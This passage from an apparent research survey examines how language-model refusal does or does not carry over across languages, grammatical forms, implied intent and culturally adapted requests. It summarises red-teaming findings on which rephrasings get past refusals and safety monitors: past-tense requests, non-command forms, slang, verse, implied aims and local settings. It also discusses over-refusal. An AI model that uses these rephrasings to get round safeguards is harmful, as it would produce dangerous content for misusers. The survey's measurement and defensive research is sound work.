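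Models trained on another language scored between 0.30 and 0.38 on Yoruba, no better than always giving the same answer. XLM-R's initial training included no Yoruba, so even if it had a general concept of euphemism, it had not learned any Yoruba words to apply it to.

Lee and colleagues also asked what was transferring. For each of four taboo subjects, they compared training on the same subject in other languages with training on other subjects in the same language. Training in other languages worked better in 7 of 16 cases, which is surprisingly often given that the model had seen no labelled examples in the test language. But the results showed no clear pattern. For English euphemisms about death, training on other English euphemisms was far better, and scores were low under both kinds of training.

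Training on two languages one after the other helps less reliably. In *When Does Language Transfer Help?*, Sammartino, Barak and colleagues (2025) trained models first on one language's euphemisms and then on another's. The largest gain was for mBERT, another older multilingual model, which scored 0.78 on Turkish when trained on English first and 0.72 when trained on Turkish alone. Most of the other gains were below 0.03, and XLM-R improved in only 9 of 20 ordered pairs of languages. Training on the second language could also overwrite what a model had learned from the first. XLM-R's score on Yoruba fell from 0.81 to 0.43 when it was trained on Chinese after Yoruba.

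These results come from models much smaller and older than today's assistants. Poh and colleagues have since added Polish and Ukrainian examples and put the data for seven languages into one format. This should make it easier to repeat the Turkish-English comparison with other language pairs and newer models. Their baselines use GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, without fine-tuning.

### Is the obstacle the language or the culture?

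A model that fails on a foreign metaphor may not know the language well enough, or may not know the idea behind the metaphor. *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding* (2023) separated these causes by training models on English figurative language and testing them on expressions from seven other languages, both in the original and in English translation. The total loss then splits into two parts:

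$$\underbrace{s_{\text{English}} - s_{\text{original}}}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{(s_{\text{English}} - s_{\text{translated}})}_{\text{unfamiliar concepts}} + \underbrace{(s_{\text{translated}} - s_{\text{original}})}_{\text{unfamiliar language}}$$

Each s is a score on English expressions, on foreign expressions translated into English, or on the same foreign expressions in their original language. The loss from unfamiliar concepts was larger than the loss from the language itself in every language except Swahili. Bad translations could account for part of this loss, since they lower the score on the translated expressions. Still, the result suggests that translating an idiom like "fry her squid" into English would remove only the smaller part of the difficulty.

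Training on more languages might help with such concepts. For *Wisdom in Unity*, Alomair, Alsubaie and colleagues (2026) assembled 742 proverbs in up to seven languages and trained five models to tell figurative versions from literal ones. They compared training on proverbs in their original language with training that also included translations. They also marked which proverbs need cultural, religious or local knowledge to interpret. The table shows how much adding translations raised F1, averaged over the figurative and literal classes.

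| Model | Gain on all proverbs | Gain on culture-specific proverbs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| mBERT | +0.07 | +0.29 |
| XLM-R Large | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.25 | +0.45 |

Every model improved most on culture-specific proverbs. The models can't simply have memorised them, because no proverb appeared in both the training and the test data, even in a different language. One possible explanation is that translations often keep a proverb's lesson but change its image, which might teach a model to rely less on the image. The German version of "No sweet without sweat", for example, is about diligence and reward, while the French version is about labour and food.

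The extra translations also gave the models more training data, which could explain much of the gain. To check this, Alomair and colleagues added either 300 English examples or 300 in other languages. Models given the other languages scored 0.03 higher on average on non-English proverbs, though there was no reliable difference for XLM-R. They didn't report this comparison for culture-specific proverbs, so it is unclear how much of the larger gains on those proverbs comes from having more languages.

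The labels are a bigger problem, because people labelled only 83 of the proverbs and other models labelled the rest. When people checked 149 of the machine-labelled proverbs, they disagreed about whether a proverb was culture-specific in 18% of cases. Only 8.5% of the test examples carried that label, so many proverbs in the culture-specific group may not belong there. The group also has only 109 test examples, and the gains for Aya and Qwen were not statistically significant in one of the two tests.

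### Does practice with one kind of figurative language help with another?

A general figurative skill should also carry over between forms within a language. Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on explanations of Arabic poems and then tested them on 150 Egyptian idioms. Accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the models were trained on Arabic grammar and general language questions instead, so extra practice with Arabic doesn't explain the gain.

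The evidence is thin, though. Llama 3.1 8B gained 6.9 points, while none of the other three models gained more than 2. The effect of poetry training on idioms was also the only clear gain among 12 averages, one for each combination of four kinds of cultural or figurative training and three tests. If the 12 averages were independent and no training had any effect, at least one gain this strong would still appear about a fifth of the time.

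Teaching the models about Arab culture did not reliably improve their understanding of idioms or proverbs. One set of cultural questions even lowered proverb scores by 3 to 4 points in the two models built for Arabic.

### Steering a model towards figurative language

The strongest evidence for a shared notion of figurative language comes from changing a model's internal activity directly. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) computed directions from figurative examples and plain image captions in one language, much as other researchers compute the refusal direction. They then asked the model to continue a plain caption in another language, without mentioning figurative language, and added one of these directions to its activity while it processed the prompt.

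They tested four models in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. Another model judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech.

| Figure of speech | Without steering | With a direction from another language |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| All 408 comparisons | 12.1% | 20.4% |

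The rise was statistically significant in 233 of the 408 comparisons, and 6 showed a significant fall. With a direction from German metaphors, a model called the kitchen the "heart of the home" when continuing an English caption about a house. With a direction from Spanish idioms, a model wrote that a boy who had just hit a baseball "grinned from ear to ear". Both are ordinary English phrases, not translations from German or Spanish. The directions seem to make figurative language in general more likely, and the model's knowledge of English determines which phrase it uses.

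Liu and colleagues then split each language's direction **v** into a part that it shares with the other languages and a remainder:

$$\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{m})\,\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{r}$$

Here **m** is the average direction of the other languages, scaled to length 1, and **r** is the part of **v** perpendicular to **m**. They steered with **m** and **r** separately, at equal strength. In 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, **m** worked at least as well as the language's own direction, and **r** worked worse than it in all 24.

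In Qwen3 8B, however, the remainder raised the rate of Italian metaphors by 48 percentage points, nearly as much as the full Italian direction (56 points). So some of what makes a model write figuratively is probably specific to the language.

In Bengali, a shared direction may not be enough to produce figures of speech. In Qwen3 8B, directions from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 19 points on average, but directions from other languages did not raise it in Bengali. The model may have had few Bengali expressions to draw on. Even when the researchers asked for the figure of speech outright, Qwen3 8B produced one in Bengali only 21% of the time, compared with 61% for Ministral 3 8B.

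The directions might have little to do with figurative language and just make the text less like a caption. One control partly supports this. For English and Chinese, directions from the wrong figures of speech raised the average rate from 16% to 23%, while directions from the right one raised it to 25%, so most of the effect didn't depend on the particular figure of speech.

A small follow-up experiment makes it less likely that caption style alone explains the results. Liu and colleagues computed directions from 50 sentence pairs in each language. Each pair matched a metaphor with a literal sentence of the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and a literal version about emotional hurt. The directions from the Chinese pairs raised the rate of English metaphors from 30% to 83%, and those from the English pairs raised the rate of Chinese metaphors from 49% to 83%.

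Steering Qwen3 8B with directions from other languages also increased the share of mostly or completely incoherent continuations from 1.5% to 21%. These experiments are about writing figuratively rather than understanding idioms, and a model could have a general tendency to use metaphors without knowing what "frying squid" means.

### How a model chooses between literal and figurative meanings

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model processes an idiom. It uses 245 English idioms that also make sense literally, in unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model predicts "old" or "sick" next, it has interpreted the idiom as dying, and if it predicts "angry", it has probably interpreted it literally.

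They replaced the activity at the idiom's words with an average, one part of the model at a time, to find out which parts mattered. In Llama 3.2 1B, the figurative meaning depended on the first four layers. Doing this to the second layer's attention, which combines information from different words, lowered the total probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. From the fifth layer on, the replacement had little effect. The second to fourth layers mattered much less when the sentence simply said that he would die, so they seem to retrieve the idiom's meaning as a unit.

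The model also retains the idiom's literal meaning. By the time it reaches the word "because", its middle layers favour the figurative meaning, while a more direct route from the idiom to the prediction mainly carries the literal one. When Oh and colleagues replaced the information on the direct route with information from the sentence about dying, the probability of the literal continuations fell by up to 0.25.

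Context influences this competition from the first layers. After a sentence about a vending machine taking someone's coins, the model still retrieved the idea of dying from "kick the bucket", but more weakly. Attention in the next few layers then brought in the surrounding words and shifted the interpretation towards a literal kick. The broad pattern was the same in three other models of up to 8 billion parameters.

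These findings describe idioms that the models handled well. In the experiments on context, Oh and colleagues kept only sentences where the context moved the prediction in the right direction. They also tested only English, so it is an open question whether a model retrieves a Chinese idiom the same way.

### Shared meanings, separate expressions

The steering results are the main evidence for a shared notion of figurative language, and the transfer of euphemisms between Chinese, English and Spanish adds some support. The poetry experiment is weaker evidence, and the proverb study is hard to interpret because of its labels. The retrieval of idioms in early layers, the larger losses from unfamiliar concepts and errors such as "between jobs" suggest instead that models learn each expression separately. The Turkish-English scores don't strongly support either view, because the training sets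 differ in quality as well as in whether their expressions have counterparts.

The two accounts are compatible. Lindsey and colleagues found that a model's first layers are much more language-specific than its middle ones. If that also holds for the models that Oh and colleagues studied, those models would look up an idiom in the language-specific layers and pass its meaning on to layers that languages share. They would have to learn separately that "fry squid" means dismissal, but after retrieving that meaning, they could treat the idiom much like the plain word.

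On this account, a general sense of figurative language would by itself do little to help a model refuse. The model might recognize that the squid is not literal, but not that the woman is losing her job. A general sense would probably help more with unfamiliar riddles, but none of these studies tested them.

Competition between the literal and figurative meanings could also affect over-refusal. If the model processes the squid idiom like "kick the bucket", a request for a fried squid recipe might briefly activate the figurative meaning, dismissal, before the context rules it out.

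## Does refusal survive a change of form within one language?

Refusal only partly survives a change of form, even when the request stays in English. Models refuse less reliably when a harmful request isn't a command, and much less reliably when it only implies its aim. Models may handle familiar idioms better, but the evidence is indirect.

### Why languages might transfer better than tenses

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that many leading models of the time, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, refused far fewer harmful requests in the past tense than in the present. This was puzzling because earlier work had found that safety training in English carries over to other languages, which differ from English far more than the past tense differs from the present.

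They hypothesized that a model represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way, so a refusal learned for one also applies to the other. Sentences in different tenses can't share a representation as fully, because the model has to keep track of whether something has already happened.

The claim about languages has held up fairly well for languages with plenty of training text, whose refusal directions are nearly parallel. The claim about tenses was a guess, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't examine the models' internal activity. They also offer simpler explanations. Refusal training may include few past-tense examples, and a model may treat questions about the past as harmless history, since many of them are.

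### Adding the missing tense to the training

Adding past-tense refusals to the training data helped, as expected if the data were the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests with a one-line refusal. They mixed these with ordinary conversations, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture and tested it on 50 other requests. A request counted as a failure if any of 20 tries produced a harmful answer.

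| Refusals as a share of training data | Harmful answers, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

All four runs used the same 394 refusals, so a higher share of refusals means fewer ordinary conversations, from about 19,300 at 2% to about 900 at 30%. Once the training included the tense used in the test, refusal carried over from 50 requests to 50 others, but over-refusal rose steeply as ordinary conversations became scarce. The 2% run looks like the best compromise, although the model still failed to refuse 12 of the 50 test requests.

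The figures for the original model seem to cover all 100 requests, not just the 50 in the test, because some of its scores are odd-numbered percentages, which 50 requests can't produce. The harmless requests used to measure over-refusal were all commands, so they don't show whether the model began to refuse innocent questions about history.

Counting any failure in 20 tries makes the rates look high. If a model had a 5% chance of giving a harmful answer on each try, independently of the others, the share of requests with at least one failure would be:

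$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} = 0.64$$

A rate of 64% on this measure could therefore describe a model that refuses 95% of the time.

### Commands, questions and statements

Other grammatical changes besides tense also weaken refusal. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 open models on 100 harmful English requests, each written in eight grammatical forms, including commands, statements and several kinds of question. Every model was more likely to give a harmful answer when a request wasn't a command. The share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once in ten tries was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the worst form than for commands, depending on the model.

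The models' internal activity doesn't fit the hypothesis about tenses very well. A classifier built only from commands could identify harmful requests in the other forms, including the past tense, about as accurately as in commands, at around 70% (guessing would give 50%). The harm signal wasn't especially clear in any form, but the forms seem to share a representation of harm, so something else must weaken refusal.

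Klerings and colleagues found a likely cause in a small version of Gemma 2. One of its features responds to commands, whatever they are about. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused every harmful request it had answered when the request was not phrased as a command. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time. When they weakened the feature, the model answered 23% of the commands it had refused, but gave harmful answers to only 8%. Harmful content is evidently enough to sustain most refusals of commands, but the model sometimes refuses harmful requests in other forms only when this feature is strengthened.

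*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) also suggests that refusal depends on more than meaning. It examined 13 cases in which a model stopped refusing and did not start again when later words restored the original meaning. Correcting the remaining difference in the model's internal activity restored refusal in 12 cases. The researchers selected these cases for the mismatch, so they cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

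The preference for commands probably comes partly from training data. In the data for Olmo 3, 81% to 87% of English prompts end in a command, depending on the training stage. To test the effect of this imbalance, Klerings and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B three times, with safety examples either making up 1% of the data or left out. The table shows how often at least one of ten tries produced a harmful answer.

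| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Safety examples as commands | Safety examples in varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Average of the six other forms | 78% | 54% | 10% |
| Worst of the six after training on commands | 90% | 85% | 8% |

Refusal learned from commands transferred well to statements but barely to the worst form, where it removed only 5 of 90 percentage points of failure. Averaged over the six forms, it removed about 30% of the failures. In the RefusEU experiment, English training removed 87% of the 70B model's harmful answers in languages it hadn't trained on. The comparison is rough, because that model had already learned to refuse once before and the experiments used different measures of failure, but it supports the idea that refusal transfers more easily across languages than across forms.

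Training can't explain the whole gap between forms, though. Even without safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to far fewer commands than questions.

Klerings and colleagues emphasise that varied examples brought the worst form down from 85% to 8%. But commands became the new weak point, at 23%. They suggest this happened because this run included fewer refused commands, while most of the model's other training still taught it to obey them.

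### Slang, dialect and translation in one test

Directly comparing the effects of form and language requires testing the same requests on the same models. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) rewrote 440 unsafe commands in other styles and translated them into five languages. The table shows the harmful-answer rate for plain English and the change in percentage points for some of the other versions.

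| Model | Plain English | Question | Slang | Dialect | French | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +12 | +14 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | −1 | +3 | +6 | +5 | +7 | +22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | −1 | +9 | +10 | +8 | +4 | +34 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +2 | +5 | +3 | +5 | +6 | +33 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −1 | −4 | −4 | +8 | +13 | +56 |

Only GPT-4o clearly fits the hypothesis. Slang and dialect weakened its refusals, while translation made almost no difference. Gemma 7B shows the opposite pattern. These models are old, but GPT-4o was the most capable of them, and its results may be the best guide to current models that handle many languages well. If so, changes of form would become a larger problem than translation as the gap between languages closes.

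Turning a command into a question hardly mattered here, which seems to conflict with *Mood Matters*. This may be partly because Xie and colleagues judged only one answer per request, so a slightly higher chance of failure would be much harder to detect than over ten tries.

### Harm that the request leaves unsaid

A user who writes in slang still says what they want. An employer could instead hint at it by writing, "She's just told us she's expecting. Please help me write her a warm goodbye letter." The request doesn't mention dismissal, but many readers would suspect that the employer is firing her because she is pregnant.

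Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* why safety training might miss such requests. People leave out what their listeners already know, such as social norms, so the text of a request may not contain the facts that make it harmful. Refusal examples usually don't state the missing inference, so a model can do well on them by learning to refuse requests that contain certain explicit words.

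They tested this on four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, using benchmarks on stereotypes, implied hate speech and discriminatory code. The average harmful-answer rate was 23% for direct requests, but rose to 67% or 78%, depending on the kind of assumption, when the harm rested on unstated assumptions. But their method changed more than how explicit the harm was, and they tested finished models without varying the training. The results therefore show a serious weakness but don't establish that missing context in the training data causes it.

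Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, isolated the effect of explicitness more carefully. Karne wrote 647 harmful English requests at three levels, with the aim stated bluntly, stated plainly or only implied, and had people check a sample to confirm that the intent stayed the same. Given eight tries at each request, Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt ones at least once, 71 of the plain ones and 340 of the implied ones.

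Two automatic graders compared the model's answers with the original requests. For 86% of the requests that the model answered only in softer wording, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. This is evidence against the objection that an implied request is simply a milder one, which the model is right to answer. Implied harm can also be clear enough for people to recognise. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, studied instructions to a kitchen robot that were harmful only because of the reason behind them. People recognised the harm in 82% of the instructions that implied it, while three automatic safety monitors flagged at most 6%.

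When softer wording only implies the harm, a model seems less likely to recognise it, whereas a change of grammar mostly makes the model less likely to refuse a request it recognises as harmful. As Karne softened the wording, Gemma's internal harm signal fell, and it was much lower for the requests that Gemma answered than for those it refused.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a small Qwen model still refused every harmful request after researchers removed alarming words. This is some evidence that refusal does not simply depend on such words. It may depend instead on whether the request's aim is clear.

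### Teaching a monitor to ignore the wording

Karne also tried to correct this weakness in Qwen3Guard, a model that flags harmful requests before another model answers them. Before training, it caught only 24% of the implied requests that Gemma answered. After training on harmful requests at all three levels, it caught 98%, but it had also learned to treat indirectness itself as a warning sign, and it flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, up from under 1%.

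Adding harmless requests at the same three levels cut these false alarms to about 1%, while the monitor still caught 89% of the harmful requests. Some of the over-refusal in GPT-3.5 Turbo may have the same cause, since its new refusals had no matching set of harmless past-tense questions. The same approach could work for idioms. A developer who trains a model to refuse the squid letter should also train it to answer harmless requests that use the squid idiom, such as a request for help with a film scene in which a man gets fired.

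Training a model to reason about safety before it answers might help more generally, because reasoning can make an implied aim explicit. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that such training makes refusal generalise better to unfamiliar attacks. But it isn't a complete solution. The early reasoning models that did poorly on past-tense requests belong to OpenAI's o-series, for which *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this kind of training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also found that models dealt safely with 95% to 100% of explicit harmful requests on average, but with far fewer when they had to infer the aim from scattered information.

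### Does the hypothesis extend to idioms and allegory?

Testing translated requests can't show whether refusal transfers to Chinese idioms, because an idiom changes the form of a request as well as its language. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests in plain English, 90% in plain Chinese and 76% phrased as English idioms. If language and form affect refusal independently, the model should refuse about 72% of requests phrased as Chinese idioms (0.90 × 0.76 ÷ 0.95). A much lower rate would need another explanation.

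An idiom should weaken refusal less than a change of tense does. "Write a letter giving her the sack" is still a command, so the feature that Klerings and colleagues found should respond to it. The idiom also replaces only one word, and refusal should survive fairly well if the model looks up the idiom's meaning in its early layers.

In *IdioLink*, Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues (2026) give some reason for doubt. They tested 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search tool can compare meanings. Each model received a passage with an English phrase such as "break the ice", used figuratively or literally, and had to find other passages with the same meaning. For figurative uses, these included passages that expressed the idea in plain words.

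The best model got 59% of its top results right, and only with instructions and extra weight on the phrase itself. Retrieving every passage that contains the phrase would get 50% right overall (about a third for figurative uses and two-thirds for literal ones), so the models were not much better than word matching. But developers build embedding models mainly for search, where topic matters a great deal, so a chat model may link an idiom to its plain meaning more reliably.

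Allegory is more like Karne's implied requests, because no single phrase stands for the harmful aim. A riddle has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Both tend to consist of statements or questions, so they may lose the help that a command gives. The hypothesis probably understates the problem for these forms, because a model might not represent the harm until it has solved the riddle, and it would still have to refuse after that.

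Studies such as *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) report that models refuse requests less reliably when they are written in verse, and other studies report the same for classical languages. However, prompts selected because they succeeded do not measure how often models ordinarily refuse.

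## Does local cultural content weaken refusal?

Local cultural content can weaken refusal, depending on how researchers add it. Models gave more harmful answers when researchers rewrote requests around a local situation, but usually gave about as many or fewer when the changes mainly replaced general or foreign references with local ones.

Most of this research concerns what a request mentions, such as local laws, institutions and conflicts. It doesn't vary idioms or allusions, so it is weak evidence about their effect. The dismissal letter request could be adapted without any idioms, either lightly, by giving the employer a Korean name, or more fully, by building the request around Korean maternity law and a recent dispute in the news.

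### Four Asian languages

In *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) compared translated and adapted requests in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. They made 500 pairs in each language, each with a translation and an adaptation of the same English request.

One request in each pair was a direct translation of the original. The other replaced the original's main details, such as the target and the method, with material that experts had collected from local news, laws and online communities. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and the experts reviewed the adapted ones for naturalness and intent.

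The table shows how often four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters gave harmful answers, first to the translated requests and then to the adapted ones.

| Model | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.0% → 51.8% | 37.6% → 44.7% | 38.5% → 49.3% | 59.8% → 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.2% → 30.6% | 17.8% → 23.0% | 24.4% → 33.5% | 62.7% → 69.6% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 25.4% → 35.8% | 35.4% → 46.4% | 58.9% → 68.2% | 68.2% → 70.8% |
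| Gemma 3 12B | 19.6% → 34.4% | 12.8% → 21.0% | 22.0% → 40.2% | 15.6% → 34.2% |

The adapted requests got harmful answers more often in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. The smallest increases, of under three points, could be due to chance, since the margin of error for a single combination is about six points. Chance is much less likely to explain all 16 increases, even though the four models answered the same requests.

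Gemma had the lowest rate on translated requests in all four languages but the largest average increase, at 15 points. Testing only translated requests would have understated its rate the most. EXAONE comes from the Korean company LG, but its rate still rose 10.4 points in Korean.

### What else the adaptation changed

GPT-4.1 scored the cultural depth of each request from 0 (no local context) to 3 (in-depth). It also gave each request a score from 0 to 5, called "category fit" here, for how fully the request specified the details typical of its type of harm.

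| Language | Depth, translated | Depth, adapted | Fit, translated | Fit, adapted | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.04 | 1.74 | 4.17 | 4.62 | 9.1 points |
| Japanese | 0.42 | 1.89 | 3.24 | 4.61 | 7.9 points |
| Thai | 0.07 | 1.40 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 11.8 points |
| Khmer | 0.15 | 2.51 | 4.32 | 4.80 | 8.5 points |

The translations had almost no local content, but across languages, deeper cultural adaptation did not go with a larger rise. Thai had the shallowest adaptations and the largest rise, while Khmer had by far the deepest adaptations and a rise slightly below average.

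Some of the rise may have come from clearer requests. In Japanese, category fit rose from 0.56 to 4.25 for toxic language and from 1.43 to 4.83 for sexual content. Harmful answers in Japanese also increased most in these two categories, by 14 and 20 points. But fit barely changed in Thai, so clearer requests can't explain the whole rise.

Harmful answers rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. The four exceptions were:

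| Category and language | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| False or misleading information, Korean | −15.5 points |
| Illegal activities, Khmer | −9.2 points |
| Sensitive information about organisations or governments, Korean | −3.0 points |
| Illegal activities, Japanese | −1.5 points |

Each combination has only about 42 pairs of requests, so even with four models the margin of error is roughly ten points. The two smallest drops could easily be due to chance, as could many of the 44 increases. The drop for misleading information in Korean is harder to attribute to chance, and the same category rose by 20.3 points in Thai. Choi and colleagues don't explain the exceptions.

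GPT-4.1 was also the only judge of the models' answers, and the study has no separate category for non-engagement. A change in how often models understood the requests could therefore have affected the results.

### Local content in English

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested local content in English and seven African languages, starting with 100 harmful English requests. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests. They also adapted the requests to African settings, first in English and then in each African language.

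The table averages the results of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. It leaves out isiXhosa, which the researchers did not test on every model.

| Requests | English, harmful | English, non-engagement | Six African languages, harmful | Six African languages, non-engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original or translated | 5.8% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 9.8% |
| Adapted | 17.0% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 19.6% |

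In English, every model gave harmful answers more often when the requests were culturally adapted, and the average rate nearly tripled. Changing only the content led to a slightly higher rate than changing only the language (17.0% against 15.3%). The two effects don't simply add together, since adaptation raised the rate by 11 points in English but by 5 in the African languages. Models also failed to engage with a fifth of the adapted requests in the African languages, which may have hidden some of the effect.

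However, the adapted requests are not exact equivalents. The originals name few people or places, so the adapted versions are usually richer in detail, as Akinode and colleagues note. In one example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about how schools in Uganda cheat in national exams. A journalist might ask the second question, so some of the extra answers may reflect a change of purpose.

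Akinode and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and compared its labels with those of native speakers. Its labels matched the speakers' majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. The low match in Amharic is a reason for caution about the Khmer results, since Khmer, like Amharic, has its own script and few language resources.

### Replacing only the details

Neuwinger and colleagues made a narrower change, filling the same translated templates with either general or local terms. The local versions got fewer harmful answers from five of seven leading open models on one test set and from six of seven on the other, though some differences were tiny.

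The second set includes Korean, Japanese and Thai. Across those three languages and seven models, the local versions got fewer harmful answers in 14 of 21 comparisons and more in 6, whereas Choi and colleagues found increases in all 12 of theirs. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams tested, gave fewer harmful answers to Neuwinger and colleagues' local versions, at 13.1% against 15.8% across 58 languages.

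The model that wrote the local versions was free to rephrase the text around a local name, so the wording could differ too. To separate the effect of wording from that of local content, Neuwinger and colleagues made another set with the wording fixed and tested two models in 12 languages.

| Version | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| General terms | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local terms, same wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |
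| Local terms, reworded | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Neither change affected the overall rate much, but different requests succeeded. Of the harmful behaviours that succeeded in at least one of the two fixed-wording versions, fewer than half succeeded in both. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that local terms expose failures that translation alone can't. That may be too strong, because different general terms in the same template also produced different results. Comparing two separate batches of general terms would show how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation.

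### Language and setting in ROK-FORTRESS

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied language and national setting separately and found lower risk in Korean. The benchmark is a joint project of the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute. Its 1,235 harmful requests concern weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military or infrastructure information. Experts wrote them to get around safeguards, using tactics such as role-play and emotional appeals.

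Of these requests, 565 have no local references and come in English and Korean. The other 670 come in four versions, one for each combination of language and American or Korean setting. Native Korean speakers translated the requests and replaced American institutions, people and places with Korean counterparts.

The researchers measured how much harmful detail an answer contained. Each request has between one and seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity:

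$$\text{risk} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here y_i is 1 if the answer contains the harmful detail in question i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the question's weight. If a request has three questions with weights of 1, 2 and 3, an answer with only the first two details scores 50. A refusal scores 0. A model's overall risk score is the average over all requests.

| Change | What it isolates | Models with a lower risk score |
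|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, no local references | Language | 12 of 14 |
| English to Korean, American setting | Language | 13 of 14 |
| English to Korean, Korean setting | Language | 12 of 14 |
| American to Korean setting, in English | Content | 14 of 14 |
| American to Korean setting, in Korean | Content | 11 of 14 |

Switching the language to Korean lowered the risk score by about 10 points on average, and switching to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. All four Korean models also scored lower in Korean, so the drop from switching languages was not limited to models with little Korean training.

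For two of the Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the effect of language was about 7 points smaller when the setting was also Korean. Lee and colleagues suggest that the language and the setting may both signal "Korea" to a model, so the second adds less. They found no reliable pattern of this kind across all 14 models.

### Could the judges have caused the drop?

An AI judge that missed harmful details in Korean would make Korean answers look safer than they are. To check for this, two people labelled 1,489 questions about answers to a sample of requests in all four versions. They agreed 94% of the time. The researchers used these labels to compare 2,024 possible panels of three AI judges.

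The panel that did best on the original English requests had an F1 score of 0.88 on them but only 0.75 on the fully Korean version. Lee and colleagues instead chose a panel that scored at least 0.78 on every version. One weakness is that all three of its members were also among the models tested.

The human labels showed the same drop in Korean for all five models checked, though it was statistically significant for only two. The drop also remained when the researchers ignored the weights and counted any answer with at least one harmful detail. Shorter answers don't obviously explain the drop, since Korean answers had fewer characters than English ones but more tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

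Refusals explain part of the drop. Models refused about 7 percentage points more often in Korean, and some also refused up to twice as many harmless requests, which suggests general caution. But even when they didn't refuse, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful detail in Korean.

### Requests tuned to English

Lee and colleagues suspect that translation weakened the tactics in the requests. Their experts had refined the English wording through repeated tests on mostly American models, and a translation can keep a request's purpose but lose the details that made it effective.

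To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced all 1,235 requests to one or two plain sentences and measured compliance. The average drop in Korean shrank to 0.9 points, although compliance is a different measure from the risk score. On average, the five closed models still complied less in Korean, by 4.5 points, while the five open models from outside Korea all complied more, by an average of 6 points. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in the open models mainly to the tuned wording, and the drop in the closed models partly to greater caution in Korean.

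*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for role-play requests. When models did not refuse, their answers scored lower for harmfulness in other languages than in English (51 against 73 for Llama 3.1 8B). The researchers suggest that models follow long role-play instructions less competently in other languages. Their limit on answer length may also have contributed, because it cut off more answers outside English.

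The same weakness could account for some of the 4-point drop in Korean settings, since replacing an American institution also disturbs carefully tuned wording.

### Do the Korean studies conflict?

The two headline results don't conflict, because Choi and colleagues kept the language fixed and changed the content, while the 10-point drop in ROK-FORTRESS comes from changing the language. Choi and colleagues had no English condition, so their study has no figure to compare with that drop.

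The studies conflict on whether local content weakens refusal. In Korean prompts, adding local content led to more harmful answers from all four models Choi and colleagues tested, but a Korean setting lowered the risk score for 11 of the 14 models in ROK-FORTRESS.

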